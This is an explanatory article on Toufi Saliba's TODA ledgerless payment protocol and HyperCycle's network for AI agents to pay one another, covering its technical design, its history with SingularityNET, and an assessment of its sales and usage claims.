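# Toufi Saliba on decentralized AI infrastructure and beneficial AGI

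## Saliba's career and his work with Ben Goertzel

Toufi Saliba is a technology entrepreneur who runs HyperCycle, a company building a network on which AI programs pay one another for work. He argues that artificial general intelligence will be safer if it arises on such a network than if one company or state controls it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work. Saliba uses a different test, which he describes in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 259*, a 2024 podcast interview. He imagines asking a machine what it would need to make itself ten times faster. If the machine asks only for time and resources, without human help, he counts it as AGI. He adds that it need not resemble a human mind, just as an airplane need not fly like a bird.

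A decentralized system is one that no single party can control or stop. Saliba distinguishes this from a democratic system, in which people decide by vote.

Decentralization is hard to achieve with money. A digital coin is data, and anyone can copy data, so a dishonest owner could pay both a shop and a friend with the same coin. This is called double spending. Banks prevent it by keeping the accounts themselves. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies prevent it with a ledger, a shared record of who owns what, which many machines copy and update together. In his talk *ALGORAND*, the MIT cryptographer Silvio Micali defined a public ledger as a tamperproof sequence of data that everyone can read and add to.

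The tamperproofing depends on hashes, which are short fixed-length fingerprints of data that in practice nobody can reverse or match with other data. In a blockchain, the usual form of shared ledger, each block of entries contains the hash of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks every later link. This security requires many machines to agree before a payment goes through, and somebody has to pay to run them. Since 2016 Saliba has worked on a way to prevent double spending without a shared ledger.

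### Startups and the TODA protocol

Most public information about Saliba's earlier career comes from him or his companies. Toda.Network, a company he leads, credits him with 15 startups, 11 failures and three successes. It says some of the startups ended up at Google and HP, and that his last AI startup became an Intel company. In the 2024 interview, he put his success rate at about 30 percent. These accounts name the buyers but not the startups, which makes the record hard to check.

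By 2017 he was chief executive of PrivacyShell, which he described to Telecom Review as a "startup factory" working with about 24 young companies. He had also hired Dann Toliver, a programmer who had built systems for NASA, as chief technology officer. Saliba says he and his colleagues wanted to remove the third party from exchanges between devices and had no plan to write a protocol, a set of rules machines use to communicate. They needed a placeholder name, so they combined Toufi and Dann to make TODA. Israeli colleagues then told them it sounded like the Hebrew for "thank you".

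The design gives each digital asset proof of its ownership history, so a recipient can check it without a shared ledger. TODAQ, a company that grew out of the work, dates the first design to early 2016 in its history, *TDN Origins and 2021 roadmap*. The first working software and the first transaction followed in Toronto in the spring of 2017. In *Whitepaper*, a summary on the code-sharing site GitHub, Saliba and Toliver offered recommendations to specialists and invited them to ask for the implementation details.

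### The TODA companies

Saliba and Toliver founded TodaCorp with Todd Gebhart, a former co-president of the security company McAfee, and Lila Tretikov, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation. Saliba was its chief executive. In July 2017 the company partnered with Micali, a Turing Award winner who had just founded the blockchain company Algorand. *TodaCorp Inc. And Algorand LLC Announce The First Decentralized Dual-Protocol Ledger* (2017) announced a joint venture, Toda-Algorand Corp., to combine Micali's ledger with TODA's ledgerless transfers. The two companies promised a platform without transaction fees, designed for more than three million transactions per second and four billion users.

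Later that year, Telecom Review reported the three million transactions per second as a speed that TODA was already reaching. The figure was almost certainly a projection. Toda.Network has since given a rule of thumb of one transaction per second for every 780 users, so three million per second would take about 2.3 billion users.

The joint venture did not last long. Telecom Review TV introduced Saliba in 2017 as chief executive of Toda Algorand, but in 2018 the company became Toda.Network. Saliba has since said only that he and Micali decided to go different ways. Algorand was by then well advanced on its own, and CoinDesk (2018) reported that it had raised $4 million in seed money, launched a test network in July and released its first open-source code in October. Algorand is still operating, but The Block's *Algorand Foundation cuts 25% of its workforce* (2026) shows it under strain. Its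 token had a market value of about $806 million when the foundation made the cuts in March. Toda.Network still lists Micali as an honorary founding member, with a note that he is no longer involved. His support is therefore evidence only about TODA as it was in 2017.

Saliba stayed on as chief executive of Toda.Network, with Toliver as chief technology officer. The company helped other firms build on the protocol. Anyone could use TODA for free, but the company provided its know-how through a license or a joint venture. Toda.Network (2018) announced one such venture that July with YouBase, a platform for personal data. YouBase was running a pilot with a health company that had 50,000 users, and hoped to reach a million within a year. Toda.Network now describes itself as a partial holding company and says HyperCycle is implementing the third version of the protocol.

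Saliba led PrivacyShell, TodaCorp, Toda Algorand and Toda.Network. He also co-founded TODAQ, a separate company that he does not run. Zonebourse's *Dann Toliver*, a profile on a financial data site, lists Hassan Khan, Saliba and Toliver as TODAQ's founders and Toronto as its headquarters. Khan, a former Canadian army officer, is the chief executive, according to The Next Web's *All Articles By Hassan Khan*.

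TODAQ has been the more candid of the TODA companies about how long the technology took. In 2017, TodaCorp and Algorand advertised a system with "no miners, no databases, no server", but the first commercial TODA platform that TODAQ built, in the summer of 2019, was centralized. The company recalled in *Five years & thousands of R&D hours later...the TODA Protocol achieves decentralisation* that customers had to connect to that platform to use TODA and could not take the proof of what they owned outside it. Its engineers began the harder job of decentralizing the design in early 2020, unsure whether they could do it, and were coding working software in the winter of 2021. TODAQ was only one of several firms using the protocol, and a company launching a new version has some reason to emphasize the old one's limits. Still, TODAQ did much of the building and was admitting something against its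 own interest, which suggests that the 2017 announcement described an ambition rather than a working system.

Most of the early uses that TODAQ reports were small. In the spring of 2018, several people used its token, TDN, to pay for manicures at a Toronto shop, one of them from an airplane over Asia. By the end of 2020, TODAQ also counted a waste-tracking project in Saudi Arabia among its first national-level work. An Asian exchange listed TDN in 2019, and TODAQ began delisting it the following year, aiming to relist it in Europe and the Americas.

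### Roles at IEEE and ACM

Saliba's biographies also list senior positions at two professional bodies, IEEE for engineers and ACM for computing, though the titles vary. IEEE's own site supports one of them. *Global AI Standards*, a page from IEEE's society for technology management, lists him as "founding Global Chair" of a special interest group on AI standards. The page, partly in his own voice, is largely a call for volunteers. He hoped to develop voluntary AI standards that nobody could repurpose to attack people. IEEE issues its formal technical standards through a different arm, the IEEE Standards Association.

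In 2024 Saliba's title was different. *Toufi Saliba*, a CoinDesk conference biography, lists him as chair of "Internal Protocols for AI Security" at IEEE, and Jim Rutt introduced him as global chair for internet protocols for AI security. "Internal" is probably a slip for "internet". Both versions are best read as Saliba's own description of his role.

His ACM title is more consistent across sources. Telecom Review called him chair of the ACM Practitioners Board Conference Committee in 2017, and his IEEE biography lists him as a former chair of the same committee. In the 2017 interview, however, he also spoke of co-chairing ACM itself, with its 100,000 members, which would be a far larger job. The evidence here is again his own account.

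### HyperCycle and SingularityNET

Ben Goertzel is the AI researcher most closely associated with the term AGI. Several people proposed the term independently between 1997 and 2002, but according to *From AGI to BGI* (Wood and Angelica, 2024), Goertzel became identified with it through a 2005 book and a yearly conference that began in 2008. He also founded SingularityNET, which runs a decentralized marketplace for AI services and aims to build AGI.

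Goertzel and Saliba seem to have been connected before HyperCycle existed. Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel* lists him as chairman of the Decentralized AI Alliance, and Saliba's IEEE biography lists Saliba as its president. That biography names PrivacyShell as Saliba's company and doesn't mention HyperCycle, so their connection through the alliance is probably older.

The cost of small payments brought Saliba and Goertzel together on HyperCycle. If AI programs buy services from one another, a single job may involve many tiny purchases. Saliba's standard example is a program that pays another a hundredth of a cent to translate a page from Italian. Processing that payment through a bank or a blockchain would cost more than the payment itself and take seconds or minutes, while the program needs its answer within about a tenth of a second. Goertzel described the same need more broadly in the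 press release from SingularityNET (2022), saying that delivering beneficial AGI would take advances in AI but also "serious improvements to available blockchain infrastructure".

Goertzel announced HyperCycle on February 2, 2022, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh. He and Saliba were to lead the project, with a team from the SingularityNET and TODA circles. They planned a "layer 2" network, which handles transactions on its own and reports summaries to a main blockchain, in this case Cardano. Its core data structures would come from TODA. SingularityNET would supply "proof of reputation", a way for machines to reach agreement that gives more weight to those with a good record. Development was at an early stage. Security MEA's *SingularityNET announced Hypercycle initiative at LEAP 2022* (2022) covered the event in nearly the same words as the press release, so it confirms that the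 announcement took place but adds no outside judgment of the design.

Saliba says that about 500 computer scientists at an AGI meeting were sure two devices could not exchange value in under a second without a third party, and that he was invited to lead HyperCycle because he said it was possible.

By the time Saliba spoke on The Jim Rutt Show in 2024, HyperCycle had become a company with him as chief executive. He said its network had gone into production the previous October. He no longer presented HyperCycle as an extension of Cardano, and said it used existing blockchains only to sell software licenses and to move money in and out.

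He also insisted that HyperCycle and SingularityNET do different jobs. HyperCycle connects AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own and may call on others for help. SingularityNET builds agents and lists them in a directory. Saliba compares agents to the staff of McKinsey and JPMorgan in the 1990s, who could at first consult only colleagues on their own company's internal network. In this comparison, HyperCycle is the internet that later let them consult people at other companies, and SingularityNET supplies the clever staff and the directory for finding them.

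That division has since become less clear. SingularityNET is now developing its own blockchain, ASI:Chain, which IT Brief UK describes as a backbone for linking numerous AI agents fairly and securely. Saliba gave HyperCycle a similar job. The two systems could complement each other, since HyperCycle is meant to carry payments in many currencies, but Goertzel's organization is evidently not relying on HyperCycle alone.

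### The Beneficial AGI Summits

The partnership was publicly visible at the first Beneficial AGI Summit, held in Panama City from February 27 to March 1, 2024. Goertzel's older conference series had dealt mainly with how to build AGI, while the summit focused on which technical and social designs would make AGI good for humanity. The summit drew 175 people in person and about 970 online. In his opening talk, Goertzel called for faster progress along with measures to "defend" against harm and "decentralize" control. Wood, who advises SingularityNET, reports that both words were popular but that many participants were unsure what they implied.

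The Beneficial AGI Summit's *Agenda* lists a twenty-minute talk by Saliba, "AGI's Missing Ingredient is almost here", on the first morning, straight after the opening keynote. His conference biography from the same year suggests what he meant, as it credits him with supplying the "missing ingredients" of an internet of AI, in which agents work together directly. That afternoon he joined a panel on decentralized technology with people from SingularityNET and related projects. HyperCycle paid for a coffee break and the closing party.

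Saliba and HyperCycle are on record as speaker, panelist and sponsor, but not as co-organizers of the summit in the usual sense. The Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023), a sponsor's announcement, names SingularityNET and TrueAGI, another Goertzel company, as the organizers "in collaboration with others". HyperCycle may have been among those others.

SingularityNET also organized the next summit, held in Istanbul from October 21 to 23, 2025. Saliba was not among the keynote speakers advertised on the Beneficial AGI Summit's website. According to Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025), a review by someone who watched online, Goertzel told the audience that decentralized infrastructure could support a beneficial path to AGI and that open development could ease global tensions. The next day Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argued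 that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence and that governance cannot solve the technical problem.

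## How TODA transfers value without a shared ledger

On The Jim Rutt Show, Saliba explained that his translation example also involves a problem of trust. Suppose agent A wants agent B to translate a page for a hundredth of a cent. If B works first, A can take the translation and leave without paying. If A pays first, B can keep the money without translating the page. People usually solve this with a bank or a blockchain, but both are too slow and expensive for such a small job.

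B faces two risks. A may have already spent the same money elsewhere, and even if the money is good, one side has to hand over its part of the exchange first. TODA mainly addresses the first risk, double spending. The second is harder to deal with, because Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999 that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee a fair exchange without a third party they both trust. TODA's co-author Dann Toliver accepts that result. *A Scalable Architecture for Electronic Payments* (Goodell, Toliver and Nakib, 2021), which received funding from TODAQ, relies on it in its design of a digital currency for central banks.

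Saliba proposes attaching a condition to the payment, so that B can spend the money only with proof that it has done the work. This could suit calculations whose answers are easy to check. It is less convincing for a translation, since B has no simple way to prove that the English is good.

### A transfer step by step

Geoffrey Goodell, a computer scientist at University College London, has published the clearest description of a TODA-style transfer. The design of Goodell (2025), in *A Protocol for Compliant, Obliviously Managed Electronic Transfers*, builds on his work with Toliver. It relies on a service that registers transfers without seeing what they contain, which is called a notary here. A payment from A to B goes as follows:

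1. A holds the asset as a file. The file contains its own history, the name of the notary that will register its next transfer, and a public key. Only someone with the matching private key can sign that transfer.
2. B creates a new pair of keys and sends A the public one.
3. A writes an update that contains B's public key and a hash of the file's previous version. A then signs the update and sends B the file.
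4. Either side sends A's old public key and signature to the notary, which learns nothing about the amount or the people involved.
5. At the end of a fixed interval, the notary merges everything it has received into a single hash and publishes it. It also gives B a proof that the hash covers A's update, and B adds the proof to the file.

Goodell distinguishes possession from control. B has possession once it receives the file and its proofs, but gains control only when the notary has the update.

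In Saliba's account, each asset is a container with a globally unique number, and the file that travels with a payment is smaller than 63 kilobytes. The network's devices act as the notary, merging hashes into one global hash every 10 to 15 seconds. Every device keeps the list of past global hashes, so the recipient can check a stranger's file without asking anyone.

The merging uses a Merkle tree. Suppose four updates arrive in one interval, with hashes a, b, c and d. The notary hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab with cd to get the root, which it publishes. To prove that the root covers c, B needs only d and ab. B hashes c with d, hashes the result with ab, and compares the final hash with the root. Any change to c would produce a different final hash.

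These proofs stay short because doubling the number of updates adds only one hash. A proof for one update among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and one among a billion needs about 30. TODA uses a variant called a Merkle trie, in which each entry has a fixed place, so it is also possible to prove that an entry is absent.

The shared data takes up little space. Toda.Network says that each device stores 32 more characters every minute, which comes to 16.8 megabytes a year at one byte per character. With Saliba's shorter intervals, it would be between 67 and 101 megabytes a year, which any phone could hold. Bitcoin's full ledger, by comparison, takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

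In exchange, owners have to store more data. B needs to know that A received the asset and has not passed it on since, which may take a proof of absence for every interval in between. *Benchmarking the performance of a self-custody... payment system* (Macpherson and Goodell, 2024) identifies this as a weakness of the older TODA design. Even at one 32-byte hash per interval, the proofs would fill Saliba's 63 kilobytes in under 2,000 intervals, or about five to eight hours. The paper's solution is a cumulative tree, whose latest root also covers earlier updates. HyperCycle would need something similar to keep the file for an idle asset small.

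### Why an asset can have only one next owner

*Simple Rigs Hold Fast* (Coward and Toliver, 2022) presents the mathematical case that TODA prevents double spending. Coward and Toliver both worked at TODAQ, which also funded the paper. That matters less for a proof than it would for a speed test, since readers can check the proof themselves.

The paper's terms come from ropes. A *twist* is a small record containing three hashes. One identifies the previous twist, another (the *tether*) can point to a twist in a different sequence, and the last identifies a table of paired entries. A *line* is a sequence of twists in which each twist identifies the one before it. In a payment, the asset is one line and the notary's published record is another.

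A twist can name only one predecessor, so the asset's past is unambiguous, but this rule doesn't stop two twists from naming the same predecessor. A could write one twist that gives the asset to B and another that gives it to C. The asset's line would then fork, and A would have spent it twice.

Coward and Toliver prevent this by tying the asset's line to the notary's line with a *hitch*. The simplest version, a half-hitch, connects four twists:

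- The *lead* is the asset's current twist.
- The *fastener* is the twist on the notary's line that the lead names as its tether.
- The *meet* is the asset's next twist that has a tether of its own.
- The *hoist* is the first twist after the fastener, on the notary's line, whose table has an entry for the lead. That entry must name the meet.

A *rig* is a structure of this kind that connects an asset's line to the line that guarantees it. The paper's first theorem is that rigs made of a single half-hitch never give an asset two conflicting successors if the rigs depend on the same unforked notary line.

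Suppose B and C both hold valid rigs that start from the same lead. The lead contains a fixed tether, so both rigs have the same fastener. Only one twist can be the first after that fastener with an entry for the lead, so both rigs also have the same hoist. The hoist's table pairs the lead with only one value, so both rigs have the same meet. B and C therefore hold the same next version of the asset, so A cannot have given the asset to each of them separately.

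Coward and Toliver extend this result to more useful structures in the rest of the paper. Joining hitches end to end lets an asset change hands many times. Stacking them lets a local notary depend on a higher one, and an owner can later switch local notaries. They prove that double spending remains impossible in all these cases, assuming perfect hash functions. Such functions do not exist, but good real ones come close enough for this purpose.

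### Keeping the notary's line from forking

The theorem depends on the notary's line not forking. If the notary shows B one version of its record and C another, B and C can each hold a valid rig, and A will have paid both with the same asset. Under Coward and Toliver's definitions, two such rigs are unrelated, so the theorem does not rule them out. Users therefore have to trust whoever maintains the top line instead of A.

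Goodell calls this a persistent risk and suggests that notaries regularly record their root hashes on a distributed ledger. The ledger would be optional, and it would grow at a fixed rate however many payments people made. Goodell and colleagues had earlier proposed that several independent institutions sign every new entry, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them. Either way, the network still has to agree on a common list of hashes, so "ledgerless" is a fair description only if it means that nobody keeps a common list of payments.

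Toda.Network gives this job to the users' devices. Each active device builds part of the tree, and a pseudorandom calculation based on the previous root determines which part. The network favors devices that are geographically spread out, to make it harder for one operator to dominate. Toda.Network says nobody can reverse a completed block "unless the entire network is malicious". This is a strong claim, since standard agreement protocols can fail once a third or a half of the participants collude. The rigging theorem cannot support it, because the theorem assumes an unforked line.

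### From a hosted service to open code

The idea dates to 2016, when Saliba and Toliver were struggling with the cost and delay of using blockchain components in applications such as encrypted email. According to TODAQ's *Almost as Good as Paper*, Saliba phoned Toliver and proposed giving every file a unique number, then using a Merkle tree and a fixed number of validators to ensure that each file had only one owner in each block of time. On an early project page, Toda promised that the work needed to settle a transaction would not grow with the number of machines, and scheduled a release for the third quarter of 2017.

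TODA Research Institute's *TODA POP Structure* (2019) specified the format for the first version's ownership proofs. The centralized platform that TODAQ launched that summer guaranteed each asset and tracked its current state.

The rigging paper mostly covers how to separate those two jobs. An owner can keep an asset on a laptop while a distant server guarantees that the asset has only one history. TODAQ worked on this redesign with researchers at Cambridge and University College London. One part of the project, Fair Exchange Without Disputes, aimed to let people swap any two digital assets without an escrow agent.

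TODAQ also removed the protocol's internal currency. Blockchains typically use one to reward people for running the machines that maintain them, so TODAQ had to redesign everything that depended on those rewards. In 2023 it built a micropayment product called TAPP, which it later demonstrated with a version of the video game Pong. Two players pay 30 cents each, and the winner immediately gets 40 cents. The rest goes to the game and the musician, whose share includes a fifth of a cent for the marketplace that supplied the beats. That fifth of a cent is still 20 times the price of Saliba's translation, but the game is a working example of very small payments.

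TODAQ's software does use the published design. TODAQ's *TODA Files*, an open-source code library, includes twists and a program for checking rigs.

The evidence for HyperCycle is weaker. Toda.Network says that TODAQ and others use version 1 of the protocol, that academic researchers are helping to build version 2, and that HyperCycle is implementing version 3. But in 2024 Saliba said that the level of detail in TODA/IP had not changed in about four or five years, which would mean it was settled before the rigging paper. Robert Moir, HyperCycle's chief science officer, told DL News that each asset carries its own ledger and that the network shares essentially one hash per "heartbeat", its term for an interval. His description could fit either design.

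HyperCycle's leaders have links to the research. Coward and Toliver thank Moir for reviewing their paper and Saliba for co-founding "the TODA vision". But these links do not show that HyperCycle's software uses rigs. The theorem is good evidence for TODAQ's design, and it applies to HyperCycle only if HyperCycle's global hashes meet the same conditions.

### Instant payments

Saliba says that B can accept the payment and start translating at once, but must wait 10 to 15 seconds before spending the money. According to Toda.Network, a payment becomes final in 60 seconds. Tusculum Technology's *TODA Protocol*, a licensee's marketing page, says settlement takes less than 60 seconds. In TODAQ's 2018 trial at the Toronto nail salon, the payment from the airplane settled in under a minute. These figures may describe different versions with different intervals, but all are far longer than the tenth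 of a second that Saliba allows for the whole exchange.

The delay matters if A cheats. Suppose A signs the same asset over to both B and C at the start of a 10-second interval. Each checks the file against the latest global hash and correctly finds that A owned the asset when the last interval ended. Neither can see what A has signed since, so both start translating. When the interval closes, the tree can record only one new owner. The theorem guarantees that B and C cannot both become the owner, but it does not determine which one will, and the other's work is wasted.

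The loss on one page is a hundredth of a cent. But A could send the same asset to 1,000 agents and get 10 cents' worth of translation for the price of one page. If A did this every 10 seconds, it would get $864 worth of work a day for about 86 cents. Agents could refuse to deal with known cheats, but Saliba says the devices may be anonymous, which would make it easier for a cheat to return under a new name.

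The design published by Goodell and colleagues lets A choose a local notary that B also trusts. The notary can promise almost instantly to include A's payment, and B can rely on that promise until the full proof arrives. They suggest that this would be enough for a cup of coffee but probably not for a car, and that insurance could cover small payments. Without such a notary, B must either wait for the interval to end or accept the risk. Saliba is right that B can start work at once, and this may well be sensible for a tiny payment, but B would be extending credit to A for a few seconds because the payment would not yet be complete.

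Saliba also argues that physics rules out a third party, because a message to a company like Visa would take more than 200 milliseconds each way. That figure seems too high, since light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second and could go all the way around the Earth in that time. Even without a third party, a message from A to B would take about 100 milliseconds if they were on opposite sides of the world, which is Saliba's entire deadline. A notary in the same city would add very little delay, so the physics is a better argument for using a nearby third party than for having none.

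Computing time may be a bigger obstacle. Macpherson and Goodell tested a TODA-style notary on a MacBook Air and found that the older design took about 2.3 seconds to retrieve an asset's proofs. Their cumulative tree cut retrieval to about 9 milliseconds plus a small amount for each stored entry, but adding a batch of updates still took roughly 1.3 seconds. A well-tuned server would probably be much faster. The results are rough, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the older design gets slower or faster as an asset ages.

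### The data behind each payment

Even small payments can involve a lot of data. At Saliba's upper limit of 63 kilobytes, 1,000 payments a second would take about 500 megabits a second, not counting the text the agents were paying to translate. A data center could handle that easily, but many home connections could not. Saliba says the first network packet contains all the proof B needs. A 63-kilobyte file just fits into the largest packet the internet's basic protocol allows, but ordinary links carry only about 1,500 bytes at a time and would split it into more than 40 pieces.

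If sending a gigabyte costs 10 cents, sending a 63-kilobyte file costs about 0.0006 cents, or 6 percent of the price of the translation. That is affordable, and most files may be smaller. But Saliba also says the system could carry a payment of a millionth of a cent, and sending a 63-kilobyte file would cost about 600 times that amount.

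## How HyperCycle connects and pays AI agents

Cheap payments help an AI agent only if it can also find other agents and get them to respond. Saliba told The Jim Rutt Show that agents inside Microsoft trust one another, but not agents at Google or Tencent. His "internet of AI" would let any agent call and pay any other, whoever owns it.

Saliba expects companies to join out of self-interest, since a connected AI could earn money by answering requests and get smarter by buying help. He also claimed that a single Microsoft partner running HyperCycle would open up every AI inside Microsoft. That doesn't follow, because the network can carry a request to the partner, but the partner can share only what Microsoft allows.

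### One request, step by step

A node is a computer that takes part in the HyperCycle network, or the licensed software on it. According to HyperCycle's *Developer Build Guide*, a node is typically a Linux machine running two kinds of software. AIMs, short for AI machines, do the actual work, such as translation. Each AIM comes in a Docker container, a standard package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The node manager handles access and money. If agent A wants a page of Italian translated, the process goes roughly as follows:

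1. A searches HyperCycle's registry for translation services and chooses an AIM.
2. A asks for the price. This requires no payment or signature, and A gets back an estimated range.
3. A signs a request, which states its intent to spend, and sends it to the node.
4. The node manager checks the signature and routes the request to the AIM.
5. The AIM translates the page and reports how much work it did.
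6. The node manager deducts the cost from A's balance.

The AIM doesn't handle payments, so a developer can sell a translator without writing payment code. Prices can be fixed, variable or by subscription. The design is sensible and quite similar to how ordinary AI companies charge for prepaid use.

The guide's payment method is less close to what Saliba described in 2024, where the payment travels with the request. In the guide, A already has a balance, and the node manager deducts the payment from it. Because A has paid in advance, it must trust the node to charge fairly and look after the deposit. That hardly matters when a few cents are at stake, but it would matter more to an agent hiring thousands of strangers, because it might need a deposit with each of them.

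TODA may still move money into these balances, since HyperCycle lists it as part of the network. The guide is evidence of working software for selling AI services, but it is much weaker evidence that each sale is a TODA payment.

### What has changed since 2022

Of the three main parts of the 2022 plan (Cardano, proof of reputation and TODA), only TODA clearly remains. The company now keeps its licenses on Ethereum, the most widely used blockchain for running programs, and on Base, a blockchain built by the exchange Coinbase. Reputation is now planned as a later feature. In 2025, Robert Moir of HyperCycle described a different idea to DL News, called "proof-of-N² work", in which each global hash summarizes useful work across the network.

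Saliba's 2024 account is closer to the current software. He described an AIM paired with a "transaction machine", which could run TODA, Bitcoin's Lightning payment network or even Visa. He said agents reached each other through ordinary web requests and would later connect more directly. AIMs still use web requests, and the node manager now does the transaction machine's job.

Saliba said that beginners at HyperCycle's hackathons had their own nodes running within three days. The license contracts are also live, and the company opened a license store on Base in January 2026, according to its news page, *Articles*. The marketplace for services, HMS, is further behind. A partner called HyperPG had yet to launch it when Moir spoke to DL News, almost two years after the network went into production. Moir said HyperCycle was focused on "showcasing practical services". The developer guide now lists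 software connections for HMS, so at least part of it exists.

### HYPC and the route for dollars

Saliba insists that HYPC, HyperCycle's token, is not money. He compares it to an armored truck, which someone could accept as payment but which normally carries the cash. The cash would usually be USDC, a digital dollar issued by the company Circle. Rutt thought HYPC sounded more like the old paper money that stood for silver in a vault, and Saliba partly accepted the comparison.

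HyperCycle's own code supports Rutt. *HyperCycleShareTokensV2*, an Ethereum contract by Rowe and Cova, divides a node's income among the people who supplied its license and its HYPC, or whoever holds their shares. The node's operator deposits the income in HYPC and the shareholders withdraw it in HYPC, so HYPC itself is the payment. Each deposit can stay locked for a period such as seven days, because an operator could otherwise buy up shares just before a large deposit, collect most of the money and then sell the shares.

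Saliba says dollars enter and leave the network through a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. A node's owner might put in 10 USDC, which the node then spends in tiny amounts. Any node that receives some of it can spend it on the network, or its owner can withdraw it through the same contract. Each transfer through the contract costs a dollar or two, so owners let their earnings build up before withdrawing them. A translator charging a hundredth of a cent per page would have to translate 10,000 pages to cover a one-dollar fee.

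Saliba identified this contract as CHYPC and said it was fully decentralized and had passed two audits. The security firm Hacken audited a contract of that name, but its report, *Smart Contract Code Review and Security Analysis Report for Hypercycle* (2023), describes a narrower system. Users can swap HYPC for a CHYPC, a unique token that acts as the container, and swap it back. None of the contracts in Hacken's overview is meant to hold dollars, and the owner of the CHYPC contract can create new containers. Hacken also found a critical bug in a related crowdfunding contract that could have locked up users' deposits. HyperCycle fixed it within three weeks, and the final score was 10 out of 10. The audit is therefore good evidence for the security of the HYPC swap but not of the dollar route, which may use a different contract.

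The dollar route, as Saliba explained it, also has a gap. Rutt kept asking what would stop someone from withdrawing money they had already spent. Saliba replied that the contract tracks all deposits and withdrawals, so total withdrawals can never exceed total deposits. But this doesn't protect each person's share. If a thief withdrew $1,000 that belonged to someone else, the totals would reveal no problem until the owner tried to withdraw it. To prevent this, the contract would have to check proofs of ownership against HyperCycle's global hashes, and somebody would have to supply those hashes to Ethereum.

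Even if the contract worked perfectly, users would still rely on Circle to honor its dollars. Saliba acknowledged this kind of risk and said Bitcoin avoids it. He also said HyperCycle stops people from using TODA for ordinary payments because an earlier attempt had made enemies of banks and blockchain companies. Anyone who wants to spend their earnings outside the network therefore has to use the older systems.

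### The node factory license

Anyone who wants to run a node needs a license. HyperCycle sells these as "node factories", each of which can grow into 1,024 nodes. Saliba compares a factory to a coffee shop franchise with the right to open more than a thousand shops. The owner must pair the license with HYPC before it works, a step Saliba calls the "AI marriage".

The number comes from repeated splitting. A license can split into two, each half can split again, and ten rounds produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024. *HyperCycleLicense*, by Rowe and Liendo, sets the rules on Ethereum. There can be at most 4,096 licenses of the largest size, each covering 512 factories, which makes about 2.1 million factories and 2.1 billion nodes. The maximum supply of HYPC is also 2.1 billion, or one for every possible node.

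Only the contract's owner can create licenses. Rowe and Liendo's contract covers splits only down to the factory level. They left the last ten splits, which turn a factory into 1,024 nodes, to a future contract with a reputation system. In February 2026 HyperCycle described this growth as "staged unlocks" tied to performance, so a buyer gets one node and a conditional right to more.

In September 2024, Saliba said on The Jim Rutt Show that a license cost $160, or $46,000 for 512, which is about $90 each. With the HYPC, a factory cost about $1,000. A deal to set up HyperCycle Korea valued factories much higher. GulfTech News reported that HyperCycle would contribute 170,000 factories valued at $850 million, or $5,000 each, alongside $250 million in cash from the partners and investors. The $5,000 figure comes from an agreement, so it doesn't show that anyone would pay that much for a factory.

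Saliba illustrated the return with a node that earns $10 a month. A full factory would then bring in $10,240 a month on a purchase of about $1,000. This could conceivably happen for one owner with a popular service. It cannot happen for everyone without enormous demand:

500,000 factories × 1,024 nodes × $10 × 12 months = $61.4 billion a year

At a hundredth of a cent per page, each node would have to translate 100,000 pages a month to earn $10, and the whole network about 20 million pages a second. The $10 also has to cover hardware, electricity and often a share for someone else. HPEC DAO's *Node Factories Explained* describes a pool of 74 factories whose operator takes 20 percent of the revenue. Unlocking nodes in stages could keep supply in line with demand, but most factories would then never get near 1,024 nodes.

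### Sales and actual use

In early 2024, HyperCycle had 347,000 nodes signed up. That September, Saliba counted factories instead, telling The Jim Rutt Show that HyperCycle had sold more than 500,000 but that most buyers were too lazy to run theirs. Pandey (2025) interviewed him the following April for *How HyperCycle Is Building the Internet for AI*, an article for a business blogging program on the technology site HackerNoon. Saliba said that sales had passed 600,000 factories and that more than 600 million nodes were now "inevitable", which contradicts his earlier statement that most buyers don't run their factories.

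Public blockchains offer a partial check on the sales. Around the end of November 2024, the Ethereum contract of Rowe and Liendo had 4,845 license tokens in 376 accounts. One token can cover up to 512 factories, so this is compatible with 500,000 sales, but it doesn't confirm them because the total includes any licenses that HyperCycle had created but not sold. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of buyers, since a pool of many people can appear as a single holder.

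The revenue-sharing contract gives a more precise number. Rowe and Cova designed it to issue 2,048 share tokens for each factory deposited. In late December 2024 there were 100,874,240 share tokens, equivalent to exactly 49,255 factories, or about a tenth of the sales Saliba claimed. This is not a count of active nodes, because owners can run a factory without depositing it and a deposited factory may sit idle. But the contract accepts only licenses with HYPC behind them, so tens of thousands of factories had evidently reached the "marriage" stage.

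Later totals can count the same purchase twice, because in 2025 HyperCycle offered everyone who had set up a factory on Ethereum a matching license on Base at no extra cost. HPEC DAO's listed total of 148, for example, consists of its 74 factories on Ethereum and their 74 counterparts on Base.

HyperCycle's use is harder to measure than its sales. The company has its own uptime and explorer services, but any count of live nodes from these would be the company's own data. Payments are even harder for outsiders to count. TODA is cheap because it has no shared ledger, but this also means there is no public list of payments.

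The token market suggests that demand was weak by mid-2026. Coinbase's *About HyperCycle* showed £15.51 of HYPC traded in 24 hours that June, with all the HYPC in circulation worth about £769,000. The price was about two-thirds of a cent, down from 4.5 cents a year earlier, according to Coinbase. At one HYPC per node, the tokens for a whole node factory cost less than $7. Coinbase's figures exclude any payments in dollars and any HYPC that owners have moved to HyperCycle's own network, as the company recommends. Still, every new factory needs HYPC, so a rush to open them should have pushed the price up.

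HyperCycle has probably earned substantial revenue from licenses. Even at the bulk price, 500,000 licenses would have brought in about $45 million, and Saliba says the company has used its revenue to invest in 21 other companies. But license income comes from people who hope that agents will pay for services, so it isn't evidence that agents are paying.

### Other ways for agents to talk and pay

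Google also launched a protocol for connecting agents from different companies, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 and later handed it to the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes a description of its skills, and other agents can send it tasks over the web. Anyone can use A2A, so it doesn't fit Moir's claim to DL News that HyperCycle's rivals were building closed systems. Saliba told Pandey that A2A had expanded HyperCycle's reach by more than 40 percent, but he didn't explain the figure. HyperCycle and A2A can work together because A2A mainly carries messages and leaves payment to other systems.

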